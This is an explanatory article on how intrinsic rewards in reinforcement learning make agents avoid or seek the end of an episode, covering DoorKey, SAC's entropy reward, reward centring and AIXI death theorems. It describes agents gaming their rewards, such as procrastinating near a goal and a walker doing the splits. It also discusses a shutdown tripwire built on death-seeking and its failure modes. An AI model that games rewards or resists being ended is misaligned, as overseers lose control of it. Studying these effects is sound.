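# How intrinsic rewards make reinforcement learning agents avoid or seek the end of an episode

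## Episodes, returns and intrinsic rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Training is usually divided into episodes. In each one, the agent starts in an environment and acts until the episode ends, then begins again. Some agents also compute a reward for themselves, called an intrinsic reward or bonus, most often for encountering something new. This is meant to keep them exploring when the task's own reward is rare. If the intrinsic reward arrives at every step until the episode ends, it can give the agent a reason unrelated to the task to delay or hasten that end.

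In DoorKey, a small grid maze from the MiniGrid collection, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The episode ends there or after 640 steps. If the only reward is 1/n for the nth visit to a square within the episode, the bonus shrinks with every visit but never reaches zero. Stepping onto the goal brings at most one more bonus and forfeits all the rest, so an agent that has learned to maximise its reward will avoid the goal and wander the maze for most or all of the 640 steps. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) analyses a milder version, in which the agent also receives a reward of 1 at the goal. Even then, the agent can do better by "procrastinating", for instance by turning left and right on the spot.

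### Returns and value estimates

At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from time t as

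Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. When γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is discounted to about 37 per cent of its value, and a reward of c at every step forever has a discounted sum of c/(1 − γ), or 100c.

In DoorKey, only discounting penalizes delay. Stalling for one step reduces a goal reward of 1 to γ, a loss of 1 − γ. In one of the settings that Forbes and colleagues tested, γ was 0.995 and the bonus for the nth visit to a square was 0.025/n. A stall therefore loses 0.005 of the goal reward but earns a bonus of 0.025/(n + 1) if the agent has already been on its square n times. The bonus exceeds the loss if the agent has been there fewer than four times. This comparison is simplified because it assumes the agent could otherwise reach the goal on its next move.

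The value function gives the expected return from each state under the current policy. The agent does not know it and has to estimate it. One way is to wait until the episode is over and add up the rewards. Many algorithms instead use bootstrapping, which builds the estimate for one state out of the estimate for the next. The return from a state equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the state that follows. So after a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm computes a target

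y = r + γ v̂(s′)

where v̂ is the current estimate, and moves v̂(s) a little way towards y. Over many steps, news of a distant reward travels backwards through the states that lead to it.

At the end of an episode there is no next state. The environment sends a done signal and the algorithm drops the second term, leaving y = r, which values everything that follows at zero. Pardo and colleagues describe this formally as the agent entering an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and yields zero reward forever.

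Suppose that the bonus is always 0.1 per step and γ is 0.99, so that every ordinary state has a value of 10. A step to another ordinary state then has a target of 0.1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10. A step that ends the episode has a target of only 0.1, because the value after it is zero, or 1.1 if the task adds a reward of 1 at the goal. That zero is lower than the value of an ordinary state only because the bonuses are positive, and it would be the highest value available if they were negative.

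### Termination and truncation

Gymnasium, an open-source library that provides a standard interface between agents and environments, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) defines termination as an ending that depends on the state the agent has reached, typically success or failure at the task. Truncation occurs when a time limit stops an episode that could have continued. OpenAI Gym, the library's predecessor, did not separate the two clearly, which matters when interpreting older experiments.

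Their example is a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent loses nothing when the car is about to crash just beyond the line, because no rewards are counted after the finish. If the finish is a truncation, the learning algorithm values the last moments as though the race continued, so the agent has reason to drive more safely, even if that makes it slower.

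Treating a time limit as termination wrongly sets the value of the final state to zero, even though the agent could have collected more rewards if the episode had continued. An agent that cannot observe the time cannot tell when the limit will end the episode. For the same transition from s to s′, the target is r when the limit falls on that step and r + γv̂(s′) otherwise, so the value estimate settles between the two.

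Where it settles depends on the agent's own habits. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent that sits in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps will see a 1/T chance of termination there. One that always moves away at once will see none. Their remedy, partial-episode bootstrapping, restricts the zero to endings that the environment itself causes:

- y = r at a termination
- y = r + γ v̂(s′) at every other step, time limits included

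They tested partial-episode bootstrapping on a grid with two goals, one worth 50 and one worth 20, where every move cost 1 and episodes lasted at most three steps. The standard agent learned to head for the closest goal, even with too little time left to get there. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping learned to head for the more valuable goal, which is the right policy for a task without a real deadline. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that trained only on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a wider study of design choices in simulated walking, found significant improvements from the same change, above all on Ant and HalfCheetah, two robots that reach the time limit more readily.

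The exception is a deadline that is part of the task, as in a game with a final whistle. The agent can earn no reward after such a deadline, so zero is the correct value for what follows. In that case, Pardo and colleagues recommend including the remaining time in the agent's input. Their time-aware Hopper agent learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain distance, a "photo finish" that would be a poor strategy if it had to keep moving.

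The targets above imply that the distinction matters in another way for intrinsic rewards, though these experiments did not test this. An agent cannot postpone a fixed time limit, so a limit that the algorithm handles correctly gives it no reason to change its behaviour. Only terminations give it a reason, because its actions can cause or avoid them. If the algorithm treats a time limit as a termination, it lowers its value estimates for the states that agents tend to reach late in an episode. Under a novelty bonus, these are often the distant, unfamiliar states that the bonus is meant to make attractive.

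### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

Extrinsic reward comes from the environment and measures success at the task, such as points in a game, distance covered or arrival at a goal. The agent computes intrinsic reward itself. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) gives the usual way to combine the two, a weighted sum r = α·r_int + β·r_ext in which either weight can be zero. With β = 0, the agent learns from intrinsic reward alone, like the wandering agent in DoorKey.

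Their survey also gives a stricter definition, under which a reward is intrinsic only if it depends on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what the information means. Hunger is then extrinsic, even though it arises inside the body. The looser definition is enough here. Whether an agent avoids or seeks the end of an episode depends on the timing and sign of the reward, and there is little about either in psychology.

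A common classification, used in the general overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), divides intrinsic rewards into knowledge rewards, for learning about the environment, and competence rewards, for mastering skills. Rewards for novelty and surprise are knowledge rewards, while rewards for acting in recognisably different ways are competence rewards. A reward for the randomness of the agent's own policy fits neither group very well. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) treats it as an intrinsic reward because it enters the return in exactly the same way as the others.

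Designers add these rewards to help an agent find the task's reward, but the rewards may still affect its behaviour after training. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Minding Motivation* on four MiniGrid tasks. They measured how differently trained agents with and without a bonus spent their time, on a scale from 0 (the same squares, equally often) to 2 (no overlap). Three ordinary bonuses scored between 0.27 and 0.99, so the agents did behave differently, though not always worse, and some with bonuses ended up closer to the best route. The comparison doesn't include how much two bonus-free agents would differ from each other, so some of the gap may be ordinary variation between training runs.

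An episodic bonus is different from an episodic return. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) distinguishes global bonuses, which measure novelty against everything the agent has ever seen, from episodic bonuses, which measure it only against what the agent has seen since the last reset. An episodic return is a sum of rewards that excludes any received after the reset. A designer can choose the type of bonus and the type of return independently. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) combined a global bonus with a return that continued past "game over".

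The table lists the main intrinsic rewards. Most of the formulas come from the works above, from *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), and from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026). A prime marks the next step, and x and o are observations.

| Reward | What it pays for | Formula | Sign |
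|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | States with few visits so far | 1/n(s) or 1/√n(s) | Always positive |
| Prediction error | Outcomes that a learned model f predicts badly, in features φ | ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖² | Never negative |
| Random network distillation (RND) | Observations on which a trained network f̂ fails to match a fixed random network f | ‖f̂(x′) − f(x′)‖² | Never negative |
| E3B | Features unlike those seen earlier in the episode, which the matrix C summarises | φ(o)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(o) | Never negative |
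| NovelD | A rise in RND novelty w, on the first visit in an episode | max(w(o′) − αw(o), 0) | Never negative |
| Empowerment | Influence of the agent's actions A on a later observation O | largest possible I(A; O) | Never negative |
| Policy entropy | Randomness of the agent's choice of action | −Σ π(a∣s) log π(a∣s); an integral for continuous actions | Never negative for discrete actions; either sign for continuous ones |
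| Log-probability of the current state | Familiar states | log p(s) | Never positive for discrete states; either sign for densities |
| "Square" reward | Observations with a low forecast probability q, given the history h | −q(o∣h, a) | Never positive |
| Skill identification | States that reveal which skill z the agent is using | log q(z∣s) | Never positive |

Most of the signs follow from the formulas. A square cannot be negative, and a probability cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm cannot exceed zero. Empowerment uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This reduction is never negative on average. The last row covers skill-learning methods such as DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), in which the agent draws a label at the start of each episode and acts according to it. The reward depends on how confidently a classifier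 can recover the label from the state.

The entries with "either sign" involve densities, which can exceed 1, unlike probabilities. An action spread evenly over an interval of width w has entropy log w. For the range from −1 to 1, this is log 2, or about 0.7, as Yu and colleagues note. If the range is rescaled to a width of 0.5, the entropy becomes about −0.7, although the agent acts just as randomly. The log-density of a state also depends on scale, so switching from metres to centimetres can turn it from positive to negative.

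So the sign of the reward depends on the formula the programmer wrote, and two formulas for the same idea can give different signs. In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues define the bonus as surprisal, the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability, and then use the squared error, which corresponds to a Gaussian model with fixed variance σ². The full Gaussian expression also contains a constant, (k/2) log(2πσ²) for k features, which is negative whenever σ² is below about 0.16. Leaving out the constant doesn't change which of two outcomes earns more, but it ensures that the bonus is never negative.

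Viteri and colleagues give an even clearer example with the rewards −log₂ q and −q. Both rise as an observation becomes less likely, but the first is never negative and the second is never positive. In the environment they analysed, which never ends, the two rewards have the same best policies at every discount factor between 0 and 1. In an environment that the agent can end, with zero reward afterwards, their signs alone would favour continuing under −log₂ q and stopping under −q.

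## Why the sign of a per-step reward matters when episodes can end

In a process that never ends, adding the same constant c to every reward makes no difference to which policy is best. Each policy's return changes by the same c/(1 − γ), and the gap between any two policies stays as it was. If the process ends after T steps, the sum stops early and the return changes by only

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

The episode length T depends on what the agent does, so the constant now favours some policies over others. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it adds 0.96 to the discounted return of a 10-step episode, 6.3 for 100 steps, and almost the full 10 for 1,000 steps. With c = −0.1, it subtracts the same amounts, so the shortest episode loses least.

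*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how large the shared part of the return can be. An agent goes round a loop of three states, and one of the three moves pays 3 while the others pay nothing, so the average reward is 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the states have values of 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting the 100 they share leaves 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, which is all an agent needs to compare them. If one state also had a way out of the loop, the value of exiting would not include that 100, so exiting would look much worse than any state in the loop.

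Adding a constant to every reward can make a task easier or harder to learn even when it doesn't change the best policy. Naik and colleagues added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward in a continuing queueing task, in which the agent accepts or rejects incoming jobs. The best policy was the same in all five versions, but standard Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action, behaved very differently across them. In an episodic task, adding a constant can also change which policy is best.

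### Two exits

Suppose an agent receives a constant intrinsic reward c at every step, including the last. At each step it can either continue, which gives no task reward, or exit, which gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, exiting immediately is worth 1 + c and staying forever is worth 100c. Staying is therefore better when c exceeds 1/99, or about 1% of the reward for exiting.

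The agent might instead stay for a while and then leave. If it waits k steps first, its return is

100c − 0.99ᵏ(99c − 1)

Each extra step of waiting raises this figure if 99c is above 1 and lowers it if 99c is below 1. So the best plan is never to leave in the first case and to leave immediately in the second. The formula also covers an agent that starts some distance from the exit. If it starts fifty steps away, the threshold for c is still 1/99, but the agent has only about 60 per cent as much to gain or lose.

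Now make the exit fatal, with a cost of 10. Taking it is worth −10 + c and avoiding it forever is worth 100c, so the agent chooses to die once c falls below −10/99, or about −0.101. In general, for an exit that pays E, the threshold is E(1 − γ)/γ. It shrinks quickly as the discount factor approaches 1:

| γ | Agent refuses an exit worth +1 if c is above | Agent takes an exit costing 10 if c is below |
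|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.111 | −1.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | −0.101 |
| 0.999 | 0.00100 | −0.0100 |

Raising γ so that the agent will pursue distant goals also makes it more sensitive to a small constant reward per step. Without discounting, any positive constant would eventually outweigh the prize for reaching the goal.

### The value of the end

Both thresholds come from comparing the value of continuing with the value after the end, V(end), which is zero only by convention. When rewards are mixed, the signs of individual steps therefore don't determine whether the agent should continue. An agent that receives −0.05 on each of 20 steps and then 10 has a discounted return of about 7.3, so it does better to continue than to end the episode with a value of zero. A penalty per step is harmless, and often useful, when the episode can end only at the goal. It becomes a problem when the agent can end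 the episode sooner in another way.

The convention can be changed by setting V(end) to c/(1 − γ), as though the absorbing state gave a reward of c at every step forever. The exit in the first example is then worth 1 + 100c and staying is worth 100c, so the exit is ahead by 1 whatever c is. Potential-based shaping, a family of reward changes designed to preserve the best policy, also depends on how the end is treated. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that the guarantee holds when the process never ends or when every episode ends in an absorbing state of zero potential.

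The zero point is especially hard to determine when a program learns the reward from human judgements. People compare pairs of behaviours, and the program looks for a reward function that explains their choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a case in which adding a constant to the learned function doesn't change how well it fits those choices. The data then can't determine the constant, even though in tasks of varying length its value can make ending the episode desirable or undesirable. One solution in the paper is to treat a finished episode as continuing forever in the absorbing state, with a reward of zero at each step. The learned rewards are then measured relative to that zero.

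Other researchers choose the sign themselves. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) learned rewards for simulated aircraft handling and forced them all to have the same sign within each task. For the landing task, where the end of an episode generally meant success, they made every reward negative so that the agent would not prolong the flight. For the other two tasks, which had a fixed length, they used positive rewards, a choice they call arbitrary.

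### Bonuses that fade

Most novelty bonuses shrink as the agent gains experience. Suppose the bonus starts at 0.1 and falls by 1 per cent at every step, with the same exit worth 1 and γ = 0.99. Leaving now is worth 1 + cₜ, where cₜ is the current bonus. Waiting one step and then leaving is worth cₜ + γ(1 + cₜ₊₁). Both include the current bonus, so waiting is better as long as the next bonus is above 1/99. This is the same threshold as before, but the bonus now eventually falls below it, so the agent stays for 228 steps and then takes the exit.

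A fading penalty affects the choice differently from a constant one because dying is irreversible, while an agent that stays can still leave later. If the penalty shrinks by 1 per cent at every step, its total over an endless future is only about half that of a constant penalty. The per-step reward therefore has to start below about −0.203, instead of −0.101, before the agent accepts an exit with a penalty of 10. If the penalty starts at 0.15, the agent does best to stay when it fades and to die at once when it is constant.

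In practice, much of the fading happens over the whole of training, so the bonus barely changes within one episode. The agent then has an incentive to survive in early episodes and loses it once the bonus drops below the threshold. Its behaviour may change later than the incentive does, because the agent has to revise value estimates learned under the larger bonus and try the exit often enough to learn that ending the episode is now worthwhile. Yu and colleagues saw such a lag with the entropy reward, where one policy took a long time to recover even though the bonus had become very small.

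### Scaling, centring and normalised advantages

Training code often rescales rewards, and whether this changes the incentive to end or prolong an episode depends on the operation. Dividing by a standard deviation keeps the sign of every reward, because a standard deviation is positive. Dividing all rewards by the same positive number also divides all returns by that number, so the best policy stays the same.

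Dividing only the bonus by a standard deviation keeps the bonus's sign but changes its size relative to the task reward. For example, a bonus of 0.005 is below the 1/99 threshold, but dividing it by a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 0.05, about five times the threshold. If the standard deviation is a running estimate based on recent bonuses, it shrinks as they do. The scaled bonus may then stay about as large as before, so that a survival incentive that should have faded persists. This follows from the arithmetic rather than from an experiment.

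Clipping, which cuts off rewards beyond fixed limits, can also change how negative a constant per-step reward must be before the agent seeks death, without changing the sign of any reward. Limiting the task reward to between −1 and 1 reduces the penalty for death from 10 to 1. A constant of about −0.010 is then enough to make the agent seek death, compared with −0.101 before clipping.

Subtracting the mean reward can change the signs of rewards. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid where the agent gets a reward of −1 on every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there as fast as possible. Subtracting the average reward, which is also −1, makes every reward zero, and wandering forever becomes as good as going straight to the goal.

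With a novelty bonus, the effect of centring depends on where the agent is. Suppose familiar squares give a reward of 0.02, new squares give 0.10, and the running mean is 0.06. Subtracting the mean changes these rewards to −0.04 and 0.04. For an agent confined to familiar squares, the future return falls from 2 to −4, so it would take any exit with a penalty below 3.96. Centring replaces this agent's incentive to survive with an incentive to end the episode, while an agent with new squares ahead of it still has a reason to continue.

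Centring still helps in tasks without an end. In the queueing task, it reduced the size of the learned values from about 268 to 0.42 at γ = 0.99, and performance no longer fell as γ approached 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) later tested it more widely and found average improvements of about 9 to 158 per cent in the rate of reward on simulated robots. To test centring on robots that can fall over, Naik and colleagues first removed the ending by returning any robot that could not recover to a starting position and giving it a large negative reward. They acknowledge that subtracting a suitable constant has also helped in some episodic problems, but do not expect it to help in general.

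Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of reinforcement learning algorithms, scales rewards by a running estimate of how much returns vary. Naik and colleagues suggest also subtracting the mean reward in continuing tasks. Doing so in an episodic task could change which policy is optimal.

Normalising advantages is a different operation, though it also involves subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the state, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Many algorithms normalise advantages across a batch of experience just before they update the policy, when the values already include any incentive the rewards created.

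With the same exit worth 1, a constant bonus of 0.05 and a policy that always stays, staying is worth 5 and leaving is worth 1.05, so their advantages are 0 and −3.95. Normalising subtracts the batch mean from both advantages and divides them by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the gap but not which action is better. Without the bonus, the advantages would be 0 and 1, and leaving would still have the higher advantage after normalising. Normalising advantages therefore neither removes a survival incentive nor creates one.

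*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* makes the same distinction, starting from a learned advantage function. An agent that picks the action with the highest learned advantage behaves the same if a constant is added to every advantage. If the designer instead uses the learned function as a reward and trains an agent to maximise its sum, the constant accumulates with every step and can determine whether the agent seeks or avoids the end of the episode.

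### Death as missing probability

So far, the value of zero at the end of an episode has been a convention of the training algorithm. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found that the same zero arises in a theory that doesn't assume it. The theory describes AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but researchers use it to prove results about what a very capable reward-maximiser would do.

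In this setting the environment answers each action with a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The probabilities of the possible percepts need not add up to 1. Some programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can pick out all of them in advance, so the theory has to allow for a shortfall. Mathematicians call such an incomplete distribution a semimeasure. Martin and colleagues define the shortfall after a history h and an action a as

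L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e∣h, a)

where the sum runs over all percepts e and ν is the environment's distribution. If one percept has a probability of 0.6 and the only other has 0.3, then L is 0.1. They interpret this as the probability of death. The agent's policy needs a new percept before it can produce another action, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again.

Theorem 5 shows that death in this sense is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with a reward of zero. The proof adds a death percept to the environment, which has a reward of zero and repeats forever once it appears. This percept gets the missing probability, 0.1 in the example. A policy's expected return is a sum over possible histories, and the new histories add only zeros to it. Every policy therefore has the same value in the original and modified environments, and the agent behaves "as if the death-reward is zero"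 even though nothing in its design specifies a reward for death.

The next two theorems concern an agent that knows its environment and has an action that leads to certain, immediate death. That action has a value of zero. If rewards are never negative and some action has a nonzero value, that value must be positive, so the agent does not choose death (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, every action that might keep the agent alive has a negative value, so the agent chooses death (Theorem 8). Rewards must be strictly negative in the second case because an agent that could collect a reward of exactly zero forever would be just as well off alive.

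Moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is the constant shift again, with c = −1. Adding a constant to all rewards normally makes no difference to such an agent, but here the reward for death stays at zero while the others move, so death goes from the worst possible outcome to the best. A designer can prevent this by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward with the rest.

These theorems cover only certain death, and an agent with positive rewards may still risk dying. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) has an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1, while the risky action gives a reward of 2 half the time and otherwise ends the episode with no reward. If successive rewards have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth ⅔. If the risky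 action's reward were 4 instead of 2, always taking it would be worth 4/3, so the agent would do better to take the risk at every step than to always play safe.

Martin and colleagues also considered AIXI itself, which has to learn what its environment is like. It can never observe its own death, so all its evidence comes from occasions when it survived. If each step carries a 10 per cent chance of death, surviving 20 steps multiplies the odds that the agent is in that environment, rather than an otherwise identical safe one, by 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The longer the agent survives, the more confident it becomes that it was never in danger. It can still believe that an action it has always avoided, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. An agent that trains in episodes, by contrast, may die thousands of times and use each death to improve its estimates.

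### Negative rewards as a tripwire

Martin and colleagues suggest that death-seeking could be useful for safety as a tripwire, a mechanism that shuts down an AI system when it shows signs of becoming dangerous. Existing proposals require someone to specify those signs in advance, and a sufficiently intelligent system might find a way around them. With negative rewards, no one would have to specify the signs, because the agent would already have a reason to destroy itself. It would do so once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further.

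They call the proposal tentative and concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. Giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be "a significant design challenge". They also warn that real agents may not behave like the incomputable ones in their proofs.

The mechanism also has a timing problem, because it responds to the agent's ability to end its own existence, which may have little to do with how dangerous the agent is. If dying is easy, the agent will do it before it has done any useful work. If its designers make dying hard, they give it a reason to acquire the abilities they worry about, because it needs them to get past the obstacles. The mechanism would work as intended only if the agent became able to destroy itself after it became useful and before it became a threat, and the theorems don't ensure this.

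### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question the link between missing probability and death. A hypothesis that stops making predictions may just leave what happens next unspecified. The missing 0.1 in the earlier example could then belong to any continuation, so the agent faces a set of possible distributions instead of one. Wyeth and Hutter examine a cautious way to choose actions, judging each policy by the lowest expected return that any distribution in the set allows. They calculate this return with the Choquet integral.

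If the possible rewards are non-negative and include zero, this cautious value equals the standard one, because the worst outcome after the last prediction is zero reward forever, which is also what the death interpretation assumes. The agent in Theorem 7 therefore behaves the same under either interpretation.

The two readings give different results when rewards are negative. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever, so the cautious agent gives the lowest possible value to an action after which all probability is missing. It has no reason to seek that action, so the conclusion of Theorem 8 no longer follows, and the tripwire would also fail.

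The range of rewards matters even when all of them are positive. In the example with the risky action, the rewards can only be 1 or 2, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this raises the value of the risky policy. The value works out to 4/3 instead of ⅔, more than the 1 available from playing safe. With the same rewards, the agent now prefers the risk only because it makes a different assumption about the steps after the predictions stop.

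Wyeth and Hutter's framework also lets a designer assign a utility directly to a history that ends, so death need not be worth zero. Martin and colleagues' theorems still hold under their assumptions, but zero is only one of many values a designer could choose. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim to have settled which reading is right. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death, and they accept that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

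## Positive bonuses and agents that prolong the episode

A positive reward at every step can keep an agent from finishing its task, whether the reward is a constant +1 in the video game Breakout, a score for imitating an expert or a novelty bonus. The best-documented case is a reward for acting randomly. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm for controlling simulated robots, includes this intrinsic reward by default. Yu and colleagues studied how this reward affects agents that can end their own episodes.

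### How SAC rewards randomness

SAC learns a policy together with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return after taking action a in state s. Entropy, the randomness of the policy's choice, enters both. When SAC updates the policy, it looks for the one with the highest average value of

Q(s, a) + αH(π(·∣s))

where H is the entropy and α its weight. This term keeps the policy from settling on one action too early. It concerns only the current state, and Yu and colleagues call it the entropy cost.

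When SAC updates Q, it also adds entropy to the reward itself:

r(sₜ, aₜ) + αγH(π(·∣sₜ₊₁))

The entropy reward credits an action for leading to states where the agent will act randomly. The usual argument for it is that a policy is most random where it has had little training, so the reward should draw the agent to states it doesn't know well.

SAC's entropy reward stops when the episode terminates, so when positive it raises the value of continuing but not the value of ending. Yu and colleagues call this reward inflation. They also use the term when the entropy is negative and lowers the value of continuing, and they note that any intrinsic reward could have this effect.

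The size of the bonus usually changes during training. SAC lowers the bonus's weight, α, when the policy is more random than a target the designer sets, and raises it when the policy is less random. The official implementation starts α at 1, so the bonus tends to be large at first and small later.

### A chain of five nodes

To test the effect in isolation, Yu and colleagues built a chain of five nodes, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts at node 0. Each action is a number between −1 and 1, and the agent moves right if the number is at least 0.8 and left otherwise. It receives a reward of −0.05 per step at nodes 0 to 3. Node 4 gives 0 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to go straight there.

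A uniformly random policy has an entropy of about 0.7 over this range, so with α = 0.2 the bonus is about 0.14 per step, or about +0.09 after the step cost. At γ = 0.99, collecting that forever gives a discounted return of about 9. A uniformly random agent can collect nearly all of it, because it moves right only one time in ten and would need over 9,000 steps on average to reach node 4.

The actions that move the agent right fill an interval of width 0.2, so a policy that always moves right has an entropy of at most log 0.2, or about −1.6. At that maximum, the bonus is −0.32 and each step gives a total reward of −0.37. Four such steps add up to about −1.5, and the agent receives nothing afterwards, so its return is far lower than if it wandered.

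This calculation combines the randomness the agent gives up on the way with the bonuses it forfeits at the end. Subtracting 0.14 from every bonus separates these effects. A uniformly random agent then gets no bonus and receives only the step penalty, which is worth −5 over an endless future. Four deliberate steps to the right are worth about −2, so leaving is now better, even though the agent gives up as much randomness as before. The comparison covers only two policies, but it shows that the average level of the bonus is enough to keep the agent in the chain.

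Yu and colleagues trained SAC and two modified versions for 50,000 steps each, with nine random seeds. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, and the agent succeeded if it reached node 4. With α fixed at 0.2, SAC made hardly any progress, and its value estimates kept rising. Both modified versions learned the task.

When SAC tuned α from a starting value of 0.2, it eventually reached a perfect success rate but needed more training than the modified versions. Its value estimates rose too high before falling to the correct level. For a uniformly random policy, the net reward per step becomes negative only when α falls below about 0.07. A smaller starting value would let α reach that point sooner, but it would also weaken exploration early in training, when the agent needs it most.

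The problem disappeared when node 4 no longer ended the episode. SAC and both modified versions learned to spend 47 of the 50 steps there, the most possible. The entropy reward still made SAC's value estimates fluctuate, but the agent now received it in every state, so it had no reason to avoid node 4. The algorithm treated the remaining 50-step limit as a truncation. All three agents in this version had a tuned α, so the fair comparison is with SAC's slow learning in the episodic chain, not with its failure under a fixed α.

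### The robot that did the splits

In BipedalWalker, a more natural task, a simulated two-legged robot receives a total reward of up to 300 for walking to a distant point. Falling gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode. Yu and colleagues started α at 1 and trained for 5 million steps. SAC learned much more slowly than the modified versions and reached a lower final score.

After 2 million training steps, one SAC policy had the robot doing the splits on the ground without moving forward. This let it continue to the 1,600-step time limit and collect entropy rewards along the way. The behaviour had begun just after 1 million training steps, when most episodes started to reach the limit. The bonuses decayed at about 1.2 million steps as α fell, but the robot was still doing the splits 800,000 steps later.

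The penalty for falling could also be a reason a robot that walks badly stays still. The penalty alone doesn't explain why SAC kept staying still for so long, because the modified versions faced the same penalty and quickly stopped doing this. The description of the splits comes from a single policy partway through training, while the differences in learning speed come from nine seeds.

### Two repairs

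The first modified version, SACZero, subtracts a moving average from the entropy reward so that its mean is close to zero. The second, SACLite, removes the entropy reward from Q and keeps only the entropy cost. SACLite still encourages the policy to act randomly in each state, but no longer rewards it for reaching states where it will act randomly later.

Neither version changes the task reward. SACZero centres only the bonus, so the agent in the chain still receives a negative reward at each step, which favours finishing quickly. The centred bonus averages zero over the agent's experience but can still be positive in states where the policy is unusually random. SACLite completely removes the bonus's incentive to prolong the episode, since its Q contains only task rewards.

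Both versions outperformed SAC on BipedalWalker. On a harder course with pits, stairs and other obstacles, SACZero did worse than SACLite, so the entropy reward hurt performance somewhat even with its average removed. Starting α at 0.1 instead of 1 helped SAC on the ordinary BipedalWalker and on a lunar-landing task. But the lower starting value made SACLite worse on the harder course and SACZero worse at car racing, apparently because these tasks need more exploration.

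All three versions performed about equally well on four locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In Hopper, Ant and Walker2D, the episode ends when the robot gets into an unhealthy position, for example by falling. The versions probably performed similarly because the robot earns its task reward by moving forward, which it can't do after falling, so a survival incentive supports the task. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation. SACZero beat SAC only on HalfCheetah, which has no early termination, so a survival incentive can't explain that difference.

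SACLite also did much better than SAC on some tasks that never end, including two in which a robot arm pushes a box or picks it up. Yu and colleagues suggest two reasons:

- The average bonus keeps changing as SAC adjusts α, so the value estimates have to follow a moving target.
- The entropy reward changes the relative value of actions and can distract the agent from its task.

Pushing fits the first explanation, because SACZero did about as well as SACLite there. The second explanation fits three of the eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated control problems, where SACLite did much better than SAC and centring did not help. An improvement from removing the entropy reward is therefore weak evidence that an agent had been prolonging its episodes. The evidence is stronger for the walker because its episode lengths also changed.

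One argument for the entropy reward is that it makes policies robust to unexpected changes. Yu and colleagues tested this in a small navigation task by adding an obstacle after training. Over 500 episodes, SAC's average return was 9.46 and SACLite's was 9.68. They call this evidence preliminary, but it doesn't suggest that SACLite is less robust.

### Survival as the purpose of the reward

The effect that hindered the walker can also be intended. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose the maximum occupancy principle, under which the only goal of behaviour is to occupy a wide range of future actions and states. Food and safety matter to such an agent only because it needs them to keep moving.

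The value of a state s under policy π is

V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ (αH(A∣sₜ) + βH(S′∣sₜ, aₜ))]

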